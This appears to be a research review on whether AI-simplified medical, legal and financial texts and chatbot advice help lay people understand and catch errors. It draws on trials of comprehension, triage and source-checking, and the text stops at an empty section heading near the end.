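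Alarifi and colleagues also tested whether clearer reports make patients less anxious. Average anxiety was almost identical in the two groups (3.24 and 3.23 out of 5), though nobody in the trial was reading about their own brain. People who understood the report better were somewhat more anxious, as were people with higher health literacy. Alarifi and colleagues infer that clarity itself can increase worry, which they call the "paradox of clarity". But this is a correlation, and people who take health worries seriously may read more carefully. The randomised comparison is the better test, although such a small gain in understanding could hardly have changed anxiety much either way.

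All of these trials compared AI rewrites with texts written for experts. Patients may be better off with plain versions written by doctors and scientists. Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, gave 150 lay readers summaries of medical research, some written by people and some by AI. The AI summaries scored as easier to read on standard formulas, which count features such as sentence length and syllables, but readers of the human-written summaries answered more comprehension questions correctly. However, the data were noisy, because this comparison used all the responses and only about a third passed the study's strict quality checks.

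In Chan and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5.2, by contrast, the 50 lay readers understood AI summaries better than expert-written ones, with average scores of 9.83 and 9.03. But before reading an AI summary, they had asked a chatbot at least three questions about the research, and the model had used those questions to write the summary. They had also read all the expert-written summaries first, so practice may have helped. The experiment suggests that asking questions and then reading a tailored summary works well, but it can't show that the model writes better than the experts.

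### Understanding that readers only report

Most studies of simplified radiology reports haven't tested understanding. In the review by Alabed and colleagues, 387 lay people rated how well they understood the reports, mostly ones rewritten by OpenAI's GPT models. The average rating was 4.04 out of 5 for the simplified reports and 2.16 for the originals. Alabed and colleagues warn that such ratings may not reflect actual understanding and call for tests in which people answer questions or draw inferences.

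The distinction between self-reported and actual comprehension tends to get lost when results reach the public. The Radiological Society of North America announced a 2026 study of AI summaries of lung screening reports in *Using AI Could Help Patients Understand Radiology Reports*, with the phrase "increased comprehension" in the subheading. The study's own title, as listed in *AI summaries clarify lung screening results*, begins with "Self-reported comprehension".

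In studies that collected both ratings and test scores, readers' ratings were a poor guide to how well they understood the summaries. In Guo and Sohn's experiment, readers rated the AI summaries about as highly as the human-written ones but understood them less well. In Chan and colleagues' study, readers preferred the AI summaries on all nine qualities they rated, including how faithful the summary seemed to the research. They also understood those summaries better on average, but individual readers' ratings were almost unrelated to their test scores (no correlation was stronger than 0.08).

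Ratings are some evidence of understanding. Stephan and colleagues' patients rated the simplified documents more highly and also scored better on them. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, ratings didn't distinguish AI from human writing, but readers who rated a summary more highly tended to answer slightly more questions about it correctly. Still, a rise in ratings from 2.16 to 4.04 could accompany a 20-point gain in tested understanding, like the one in the German hospital, or a gain of two or three points.

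### Contracts and personal finance

People can understand the words of a contract and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. *Read But Not Understood?* reports experiments with about 2,500 American homeowners, who judged whether a typical insurance policy would cover various kinds of damage. Some saw the relevant excerpts from the most common policy, while others relied on their general beliefs. No AI had rewritten the excerpts. Seeing them made people more accurate in three of the seven cases, by 13 to 34 points, but less accurate in three others, by 18 to 33 points, and made no significant difference in the seventh. People who saw the excerpts were also more confident.

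The likely explanation is that insurance policies often state broad cover first and limit it later. A homeowner who reads that the policy covers damage to the building may stop before reaching the exclusion that applies to her. The researchers call this explanation speculative, but it fits the three cases in which reading the policy did harm. Income and sophistication made no clear difference to how well people did.

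A model that simplified such a policy sentence by sentence would leave the promise and the exclusion apart, so readers could still be misled. It could do better by putting the two side by side, and models can be good at finding exclusions. In one of the cases, OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, found coverage issues that the insurance experts who wrote the question had at first overlooked. But if a summary keeps the promise and drops the exclusion, even a homeowner who reads all of it will get the answer wrong.

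Plain wording seems to help with contracts, even for professionals. According to Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows*, 105 American attorneys understood and remembered contract excerpts better in plain English than in traditional legal language. They did better than lay people overall, so plain wording doesn't remove the advantage of legal training. A second group of attorneys thought the plain versions were no less enforceable. But the law professor Jeremy Telman cautioned in Scientific American that courts have already interpreted some of the old phrases, and nobody knows how they will read a new one.

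AI rewriting has produced smaller gains for legal and financial texts than for medical ones. In the Google experiment, accuracy rose by 3.5 points for legal documents such as leases, and by 5.5 points for financial texts on subjects such as tax and employment. Guidroz and colleagues call both gains significant but give no margins of error. The margin for the biomedical texts, which had a similar number of readers, was about six points either way. If the legal and financial results are about as uncertain, the legal gain could easily be chance, and the financial gain is borderline. Readers' confidence rose significantly for both kinds of text. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that confidence "is not a good proxy for comprehension", and the insurance experiments suggest the same.

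### Why understanding a summary doesn't expose its errors

A comprehension test measures whether a reader's answers match what the questioner takes to be correct. Understanding a faithful summary leads to correct answers, but when a summary is wrong, the readers who understand it best will be the most reliably misled. None of these trials asked people to tell a faithful version from an unfaithful one, so they didn't measure readers' hit rate or false acceptance rate. Stephan and colleagues checked every simplified document against a list of the original's contents and gave patients only the versions that passed.

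Good scores can also hide an error that the questions don't cover. The biggest gain on any question in the Google experiment, 38 points, was for the text about lung scarring and emphysema. That question was about what happens to the lungs, so a reader could answer it correctly and still come away believing that the disease was becoming more common. Questions about legal summaries can be even coarser. *Translating Legalese* (2023) tested GPT-4 summaries of court opinions on 120 people, but its recall questions covered only the area of law and the general direction of the decision, so a summary could get both right and still misstate the court's reasons.

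In the clearest example, Horr, Walther and colleagues (2026) gave 100 adults in a radiology waiting room in Kiel either a fictitious brain MRI report or a version simplified by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, without telling them that AI was involved (*Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification*). The report described a probable meningioma, a tumour of the membranes around the brain that is usually benign. Two radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience, had checked the simplified version for additions and omissions. Yet it still contained three claims that the original did not establish: that the tumour was causing the patient's headache, that the blood supply to the brain was normal, and that a thickened sinus lining was mild chronic inflammation.

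The radiologists either missed these changes or thought them harmless. Readers of the simplified version, who had no original to check it against, rated it 4.03 out of 5 for tone and trust, while readers of the original rated theirs 2.83. Horr and colleagues didn't test understanding, but a test might have made the simplified version look even better, since anyone who concluded from it that the tumour caused the headache would have understood it correctly.

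That kind of mistake matters because it can change what a patient decides to do. Someone who believes that a tumour is causing her headaches may be more willing to have it removed. The knee patient could be misled in the same way by a summary that read "your knee hurts because the meniscus is torn", since her scan doesn't show whether the tear is causing the pain.

Errors like these don't mean patients should avoid simplified reports. In the studies that Alabed and colleagues pooled, 7.2% of simplified reports contained an error, and 0.9% contained a clinically significant one, though the second figure comes from only two studies. Even if 7.2% of the simplified documents in the German trial had been faulty, and every reader of a faulty one had got every question wrong, readers of simplified documents would still have answered about 76% of questions correctly, compared with 62% for the originals.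 But patients with faulty summaries have no way of knowing this, and may feel as well informed as everyone else.

Showing the original next to the summary is the obvious remedy, and Alabed and colleagues report that patients want this. Some radiology tools already link the two texts. TermSight, a reading tool that researchers tested with 20 people, links its plain-language summaries of online terms of service to the original clauses. Such links make some errors easy to catch, such as a £200 fee listed as £20 in the summary.

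Readers would still miss other errors when making this comparison. To catch the mistake about the headache, a patient would have to notice that the radiologist never connected the headache with the tumour, and realise that this mattered. Omissions are even harder to catch, because a summary can't link to a clause it leaves out. A homeowner who follows the link from "your policy covers damage to the building" will find a clause that confirms this, but may never reach the exclusion further down.

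## What is lost between a lay person's description and a chatbot's advice

A radiologist chooses which facts go in a scan report, but people who ask a chatbot about symptoms, a legal dispute or their savings have to choose the facts themselves, often without knowing which ones matter. The knee patient might write that her knee hurts on the stairs and leave out that it sometimes locks, because she thinks of that as stiffness. A surgeon would ask about locking, but if the chatbot doesn't, it may give her advice suited to a knee that doesn't lock.

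### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues measured how much gets lost in such conversations in a randomised trial of 1,298 UK adults, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, February 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common health problems and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider, and their combined lists became the answer key.

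Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a level of care and named the conditions behind that choice. Three groups could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, 2024 models that newer ones have since overtaken. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Bean and colleagues collected 600 answers from each group between August and October 2024.

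An answer counted as right if it included at least one condition from the doctors' list. The table shows this measure at each stage, from the model working alone to the user's final answer.

| Share that included a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's side of the conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
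| User's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

When given the whole scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. In about a quarter of the cases, the relevant condition was lost when a person described the scenario instead. In about another third, it came up in the conversation but was missing from the person's answer. Command R+ did worst alone, but its conversations contained a relevant condition most often (the margins of error overlap, so this may be chance).

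The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with chatbots. If a third of the chatbot users named one, then about 47% of the control group did. The control group was also more likely to name the serious conditions that doctors call red flags. One possible reason is that a health website lists the symptoms of each condition, so readers can compare the list with everything they know about the case, without having to guess in advance which symptoms are worth typing.

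Choosing the right level of care matters more to a patient than naming the condition, but the chatbots made no clear difference to that choice. About 43% of all participants chose the right level, compared with 20% for random guessing, and every group tended to underestimate the urgency. When the models were given the whole scenario, they chose the right level 56.3% of the time on average, so a user who described everything and always followed the model would still have been wrong in more than four cases out of ten.

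### Why users barely filtered the suggestions

The models' replies included an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. If users had picked at random from the models' suggestions, about 34% of their picks would have been correct, so their own judgment added less than five percentage points.

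The same figures give a hit rate and a false acceptance rate. In 100 conversations, the models made about 75 right suggestions and 146 wrong ones, and users listed about 51 right conditions and 82 wrong ones. If everything on the users' lists came from the conversations, they accepted about 69% of the right suggestions and 56% of the wrong ones. That is a d′ of about 0.3, within the range Palod and colleagues' participants achieved on exam problems. The calculation is rough because it multiplies averages and some users will have added conditions of their own.

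The scoring rule makes this stage look somewhat worse than it was. One match was enough for an answer to count as correct, and wrong guesses weren't penalized, so a user who copied out every condition the model mentioned would have scored about 66% to 73%. Shortening the list could only lower the score. The models working alone may also have named more conditions than the one or two that people typically listed, which would explain part of the fall from 94.9%. But a patient can't act on every condition at once, so users needed to keep the right ones when they shortened the list, and they hardly managed to do that.

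### What happened in the conversations

Bean and colleagues closely read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. In seven of those 16, users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to the model's questions and sometimes unprompted. In the other nine, the model had only the information from the first message.

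In one gallstones conversation, the user mentioned severe stomach pains but not where the pain was or how often it came, and Command R+ suggested indigestion. According to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, Bean thinks chatbots should ask follow-up questions as doctors do, and users shouldn't have to write the perfect question.

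Two users given the same headache scenario got opposite advice from GPT-4o. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o recommended emergency care. The other knew this too but left it out, and GPT-4o recommended a dark room and painkillers without asking about it. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency in the model, and in part it was, since a severe headache with a stiff neck and light sensitivity can mean meningitis however it starts. But the omission also mattered, because sudden onset is an important sign of bleeding in the brain, which the patient in the scenario had.

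Some errors were not caused by missing facts. In two conversations, the model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones when the user gave more detail. In two others, it gave too much weight to a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One conversation included both part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

Some users did correct or test the model, though. One steered Llama 3 away from a misreading of kidney stone symptoms and reached the right conclusion. Another seems to have deliberately held back some symptoms and used them later to test the conditions the model suggested. This is a way to check a diagnosis, since a wrong one is less likely to fit symptoms the model wasn't given. But holding back symptoms can also lead the model to a wrong diagnosis if the right one depended on them.

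Testing for such failures without people would be much cheaper for developers, but the usual substitutes didn't predict them. Models sometimes scored above 80% on multiple-choice exam questions about the same conditions for which their users scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also had GPT-4o play the patient. These simulated patients identified a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did well in different scenarios from real people. Several newer studies use simulated patients or clients, so their results may also be too optimistic.

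The human participants weren't ill either. Someone with a real pain in her side can say where it hurts even if no scenario tells her, and she has more reason to keep asking than someone who is paid £2.25 to take part. She may also be too frightened to read carefully. Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *More than Decision Support*, followed 25 patients for four weeks and found that, in real use, they returned to chatbots repeatedly, before and after seeing doctors. A patient who forgets to mention a fact at first may therefore mention it later. However, the control group in Oxford worked in the same artificial setting, so the setting doesn't easily explain why people with chatbots named fewer relevant conditions.

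### The same loss in law and finance

People describing a legal dispute also leave out facts that decide it. In a small pilot for *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 undergraduates, half of them law students, read the facts of real Chinese civil cases for two minutes per case, then wrote from memory to a legal assistant as if they were the person suing. The law students included 86.6% of the details that experts considered key to the dispute, while the other students included 68.1%, although their messages were only slightly shorter.

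Eight people per group is very few, and the task tested memory as well as judgment. A law student may remember the date of a written demand for payment because she knows what the demand is for. Real claimants don't have to memorise their dispute in two minutes, but they still have to decide what to mention, and some will leave out facts that hurt their case.

An incomplete description does less harm if the model flags what is missing. Zhang and colleagues gave three language models consultations that lacked essential details, and the models explicitly flagged the gaps only 4.2% to 7.3% of the time. In 34.4% to 41.3% of cases, they predicted the verdict right away. Someone deciding whether to sue would then have a prediction for a case that differs from hers in facts the court will consider.

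With financial advice, the effect of people's own wording is easier to isolate. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 US adults to describe their finances to a chatbot and request advice on spending and investing. They then simulated whole lives in which people followed GPT-5.2's advice every year. At each age, the simulation took a prompt from a respondent of similar age, income and employment, and replaced the respondent's details with the simulated person's. This let the researchers compare prompts from different groups without one group starting out richer.

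Simulated people who used prompts from respondents with high financial literacy had about 5% more wealth at 60 than those who used prompts from respondents with low literacy. The gaps were similar in size between men's and women's prompts, and between prompts from people who had and hadn't used AI for financial guidance before. The model recommended putting less into shares when prompts came from women and from people with low financial literacy, and saving less when they came from people new to AI advice.

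Choukhmane and colleagues measured how much of the gender difference came from the wording by randomly adding labels such as "I am a man" to prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender. About two-thirds of the difference in recommended holdings of diversified share funds came from what men and women had written. The other third came from the model, which recommended more shares when the same prompt had a male label. Results were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

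Some of the difference due to wording may be appropriate. A woman who writes that she couldn't bear to lose her savings should probably get more cautious advice, even if it leaves her with less money on average. A 5% difference in wealth is also small compared with what happened in Oxford. Following the advice would have moved most respondents closer to what economists recommend, with bigger savings buffers and more diversified investments. That advice suits most people however they describe themselves, but a chatbot that isn't told about one symptom can mistake an emergency for a headache. Still, a more structured prompt, which spelled out the person's finances and asked for lifetime planning, led to steadier spending over the simulated lives than a vague description did.

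### A triage test with no patients

A widely reported test of ChatGPT Health, the health service OpenAI launched in January 2026, involved no lay users. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues gave it 60 scenarios written by clinicians, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and gender. According to Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?*, the service recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that needed no doctor. It assessed textbook emergencies, such as strokes, correctly every time.

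Recommendations in borderline cases also shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the scenario mentioned that friends or family had played down the symptoms. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) gives the odds ratio as 11.7, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 36.6. Advisory Board reports this as "almost 12 times more likely", which is not what an odds ratio means. Real patients often repeat such reassurance, so this may be one of the more worrying results of the test.

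OpenAI replied that the test didn't reflect normal use, because people are meant to answer follow-up questions and give more context. The test's instructions did rule that out, since they required the model to pick one of four letters using only the information in the message, even if it would normally ask a question first.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found that the 51.6% comes from four scenarios, two about asthma and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. ChatGPT Health answered 16 versions of each, and 33 of its 64 answers recommended less urgent care than the answer key. Of those 33, 28 were about asthma, and a doctor who reviewed the scenarios for the study didn't agree that the asthma cases had to go to an emergency department. The other five were among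 the 32 answers about ketoacidosis, a miss rate of about 16%. A misinformation researcher quoted by Advisory Board put the risk for that condition at "50/50", which is far too high.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues then ran the original scenarios through six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the same four emergencies, the models advised less urgent care than the answer key 17% of the time in the original format. This rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the scenarios as a patient might put them and let the models answer freely, but was only 21% when the models had to answer the same patient messages with a single letter. Every free-text answer counted as a miss advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and usually the same day. For suspected ketoacidosis without lab results, for example, the models typically recommended checking glucose and ketones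 at once, and going to an emergency department if they were high or the patient couldn't check them.

This supports OpenAI's reply up to a point. Across all 60 scenarios, 37% of the free-text answers asked the patient at least one question, and 60% made going to hospital conditional on something the model didn't know. A test that scores only the first message can't show what would happen next. But a conditional plan also leaves more to the patient, who has to own a meter, read it correctly, notice that her breathing has changed and remember the threshold. The Oxford participants did badly at much simpler tasks, such as copying down the right condition from a list of two or three. Whether OpenAI is right therefore depends on how well real people answer the questions and carry out the plan, and neither study included real people.

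Newer models also make some mistakes that follow-up would not excuse. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on patients' questions about breathing problems, again without lay users. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes recommended less urgent care than acute cases needed.

### Chatbots that ask first

Asking the right questions is a large part of a doctor's skill. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which the doctor's diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final one in 66 cases. Chatbots seem to be getting better at asking. The Star reports that, in OpenAI's own data, current ChatGPT models ask follow-up questions about six times as often as the version in the Oxford trial.

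Chatbots often ask questions too late, though. In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four cases that began with a vague, harmless-sounding message. One patient wrote that she was throwing up and thought it might be food poisoning. She mentioned only later that she had diabetes and had skipped her insulin. In 9 of 12 first replies, the models gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. Many of these replies also contained good questions, but a sick person who reads about sipping water and eating dry toast may close the chat before reaching the questions.

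A short instruction to ask first and advise later reduced the 9 replies to none. This suggests that the models' default behaviour is at fault more than their medical knowledge, although we can't tell how common the problem is from four cases chosen to show it. In the vomiting case, a question about chronic illness or regular medicines would have brought up the diabetes, but none of the three models asked it in its first reply, and even with the instruction only one did.

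The best evidence that asking users questions helps comes from people with real symptoms. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to one of five chatbots built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model. One let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user, with either the standard questions doctors learn or questions the model chose. Each chatbot then listed possible diagnoses, and clinicians checked whether the top five included the one the participant later reported getting from a doctor or other professional.

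The four interviewing chatbots were on average 28% more accurate than the one that let users lead. The standard questions led to the right diagnosis in 77.5% of cases and the model's own questions in 72.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People also seem willing to cooperate. *Towards Better Health Conversations*, an earlier Google study, found that users of a chatbot that sought context supplied clarifying facts far more often than users of an ordinary chatbot, who were more likely to change the subject or leave.

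The exact figures may be unreliable. Only 1,228 of the participants reported a diagnosis, and the clinicians assessed 517 of those cases. People who went to a doctor may have had clearer or more serious symptoms than the rest, and some may have misremembered what the doctor told them. But these problems affected all five chatbots, so they are unlikely to explain the advantage of interviewing.

Chatbots have also begun to interview patients in clinics. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study at one hospital in which doctors watched every conversation. The doctors stepped in to correct or add something in up to six conversations, but never had to end one for safety reasons. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the patients got better care.

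Legal consultations are harder because the missing fact depends on the kind of dispute. Zhang and colleagues tested recent models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, on consultations based on 432 real Chinese judgments, and explicitly told them to ask when something essential was missing. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored only 0.72 out of 1 at telling complete consultations from incomplete ones. When it had to ask, it asked at least one relevant and answerable question in 74% of cases. After asking, the models still predicted verdicts about 24% worse on average than when they had the full facts from the start. The client was another language model, which answered only what it was asked. Real clients might volunteer more or misunderstand the question.

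So current models still lose some of the facts, though far fewer when they conduct a proper interview. We know much less about the other half of the Oxford failure, in which users saw a right answer and didn't pick it. SymptomAI's accuracy figures measure the chatbot's list of diagnoses, and nobody scored what participants concluded from it. A trial in China could help fill this gap. According to Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, it randomly assigned people to DeepSeek or a search engine and compared their decisions with their own first guesses. It enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025, so even this trial used models that are now more than a year old.

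Better models could reduce this loss even if users got no better at rejecting wrong suggestions, because fewer of the suggestions would be wrong. But this only works if the model gives just a few good suggestions. A list of five diagnoses is more likely to include the right one than a list of two, which raises the accuracy score, but if only one of the five is right, the patient has to reject four wrong ones.

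## Which supporting information helps lay readers catch wrong answers

The knee patient has to decide whether to believe the chatbot's answer. The chatbot can help by explaining its answer, linking to its sources, quoting passages, or arguing both for and against the answer. She can also look for contradictions herself. Any of these can expose a wrong answer, but most can also make one seem more convincing.

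### Explanations and the cost of checking

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations help people catch an AI system's mistakes, using three sets of problems and a system about as accurate as the participants. People did better with the system's advice than they or the system did alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. They only made people more likely to accept the advice, whether or not it was right.

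Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only when they let a person check the answer. Suppose an AI system's answer is that a maze has a way out. A person must either trust that answer or solve the maze herself. If the system also draws the path, she can quickly confirm the answer by checking that the path crosses no walls. If the path does cross a wall, the answer may still be right, because the maze could have another way out.

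Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier experiments by whether the explanations allowed this kind of check. People and AI together did better than either alone in the five experiments where they did, but the explanations never clearly produced that result in the other 24. This pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because Fok and Weld sorted the experiments after the results were published. But it helps explain why so many explanations had failed. Most described which features had influenced the AI system, which doesn't show whether its answer is right.

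Some chatbot answers, like the maze solutions, can be easy to check with the right supporting information. If a chatbot says that a fund charges 0.5% a year, it can quote the charge from the fund's fact sheet. But no quotation will settle whether the patient needs her knee operation. Fok and Weld argue that most tasks don't allow easy checking, whatever the explanation.

### One-sided explanations

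An explanation of why an answer is right gives readers more statements to check against what they already know. If one is plainly false, they have a reason to doubt the answer. But readers who know little about the subject mainly learn that someone can argue for the answer, and a language model can argue for almost any answer.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people each judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to check. Those who saw only the claims were right 59% of the time. Accuracy was 74% among those who also saw a verdict and explanation from GPT-3.5, which newer models have long since surpassed, and 73% among those who instead saw ten passages from Wikipedia. Reading the passages took about two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for the explanation.

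Despite the similar averages, the accuracy of people who read GPT-3.5's explanation depended heavily on whether its verdict was right. They were right 87% of the time when it was right, but only 35% of the time when it was wrong, which is worse than the 49% that people managed with no help. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even if the quotes or the reasoning were wrong.

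The same thing happened in a more recent trial with a different task. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 American adults to check details that an AI model had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the details were plausible errors that the researchers had told the model to produce. One group could open the whole article, another saw three passages that a search program had picked from it, and a third saw an explanation written by GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from 2025.

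Overall accuracy was similar in the three groups (85.7% with the article, 83.1% with passages and 80.8% with explanations), and the differences could be due to chance. But people with explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers, compared with 71.5% for those with the article and 64.7% for those with passages. Together, these figures imply that the explanation group accepted about 60% of the wrong answers, more than twice the share in either other group. They might have accepted even more if every explanation had supported its answer, but for some wrong answers the model didn't follow its instructions and explained why the answer was incorrect.

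### Links to sources

A link lets the reader compare an answer with something the chatbot didn't write. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested links and explanations on 308 American adults. Each person answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from a made-up chatbot called Theta that was wrong half the time. (Its text came from ChatGPT running GPT-4o, a 2024 model.)

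Links reduced agreement with Theta's wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with its right answers from 67.2% to 73.4%. Explanations without links raised agreement with both. Without links or explanations, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

The links helped, although few people used them. Participants opened at least one link for only 22% to 28% of the answers that had them, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open any. The difference may be partly because more careful people open more links. Most people who opened a link next to a wrong answer still got the question wrong, even though the links were real, relevant and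 mostly accurate.

Other studies have found even lower rates. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students judged the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, and the highest click rate was about 12%, for ChatGPT. People may check more when someone is watching. In a smaller study that Kim and colleagues ran first, 16 people described their thoughts aloud while using ChatGPT and opened sources about 64% of the time.

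People's own reports are consistent with occasional checking. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI chatbots at least monthly. Nearly 95% said they checked answers some of the time, most often by searching online or looking at the chatbot's sources. Only 14 said they always checked.

Leaving links closed can be sensible. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who opened links spent about a minute longer on the question. If a chatbot is wrong once in 20 answers, someone who opens the links every time will spend about 20 extra minutes for each wrong answer she meets, and she may still not recognise the error. That time is worth spending to check a dose of medicine but not trivia, and she has to know beforehand which answers are worth checking.

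Many answers also lack a link that the reader can open. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges from chatbot conversations that users had shared or donated, all from 2025 or earlier. Among answers with a checkable claim, 31.9% used wording that appealed to research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a written-out web address. The saved records may have lost some links, so the true gap is probably smaller. Users questioned or disputed 28.7% of these answers in their next message. Asking "Are you sure?" takes little effort, but the reply comes from the same system that made the claim.

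Several participants told Kim and colleagues that a source can make an answer seem more credible even if nobody opens it. In an experiment with 5,151 American adults, Warren, Eser and colleagues found that this effect was small at most. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a house plant, a physics problem or a blood pressure drug. Adding source icons, which nobody could open, didn't clearly change how accurate people thought the answer was. People rated right answers only slightly higher than wrong ones (3.78 versus 3.63 out of 5), although one wrong answer gave a starting dose five times too high. A label describing the chatbot as highly confident, rather than not very confident, raised ratings by about as much as being right did, and the researchers put both labels on right and wrong answers alike.

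### Quoted passages

Quoting the relevant part of a source saves readers most of the effort of opening it. Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight people, who tended to prefer excerpts for this reason and because an excerpt shows exactly which words are meant to support the claim.

Making evidence easy to reach seems to change behaviour a lot. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people judge verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. The verdicts came from Qwen2.5-14B, a small 2024 model, and half were wrong. Participants could click on two boxes to read the documents behind each verdict without leaving the page. This time, 64% of people opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. (The experiment also forms a chapter of a doctoral thesis by Sun (2026), *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied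 Explanations*.)

These participants chose to use 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues also varied the explanation. Some people read why the model had reached its verdict, others read what made it more or less certain, and a third group saw only the verdict and a certainty score. The type of explanation made no clear difference to which verdicts people used. But 83% of the group without a written explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% of the two groups with one. So some readers use an explanation as a substitute for the evidence, even when the evidence is one click away.

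The researchers conclude that access to the evidence enabled people to evaluate the verdicts successfully. That may be right, but every participant had access, so the experiment can't show how well they would have done without it. The task also encouraged checking, because people could only use the verdict or "do more research", and choosing more research had no downside.

A passage can fail because it is incomplete. In the trial by Irons and colleagues, the form of support made no clear difference to accuracy on simple details, such as where a study took place. For answers that combined several points, such as a list of threats to an animal, people given the whole article were more accurate than people given an explanation, and probably more accurate than people given passages. Three paragraphs may not contain everything on such a list, and a reader can't tell whether an item missing from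 them is false or appears elsewhere in the article. Similarly, in the study by Si and colleagues, the ten Wikipedia passages lacked some of the evidence people needed for nearly a fifth of the claims, and accuracy was much lower on those claims.

Readers may also judge a passage by the wrong features. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues removed the sources' names, and some participants tried to guess how reliable a document was from its style. One participant took numbers and data as a sign of a respectable source, though a misleading document can contain plenty of both.

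### Contradictions

A contradiction is one of the few signs of error that a reader can notice without knowing the subject. Theta's answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it then listed Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million. Anyone who compares the two numbers can see that the answer is wrong and that the correct share is about half.

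Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers with these explanations, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. With only three examples, something else about those questions could explain part of the difference. Most people still accepted the answer, even though the contradictions were in short paragraphs about everyday facts. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, when people correctly rejected a wrong explanation, the reason they gave most often was that it contradicted itself (41% of cases).

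Readers can also look for contradictions by asking the same question again in a new chat. If the two answers conflict, at least one is wrong, but agreement is much less informative because a model that has learned a false claim may repeat it every time. Newer models contradict themselves less often within a short answer, so this check will probably catch a smaller share of their errors.

### Arguments for and against

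When a model argues both sides, readers may notice that one argument is weak, and they at least see that the question is open. Si and colleagues showed one group GPT-3.5's best arguments for and against each claim, without a verdict. On claims GPT-3.5 had judged wrongly, people's accuracy rose to 56%, from 35% with a one-sided explanation. On claims it had judged correctly, their accuracy fell from 87% to 73%.

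When GPT-3.5 had no good argument for one side, what it wrote for that side occasionally supported the other side instead, and readers chose the answer that both arguments supported. But it could also make up a fact. For example, when it argued for and against the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in all-time wins, it ranked him third in the argument for the claim and fifth in the argument against it. A reader who doesn't follow baseball can't tell which number GPT-3.5 made up.

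### Less acceptance or better judgment

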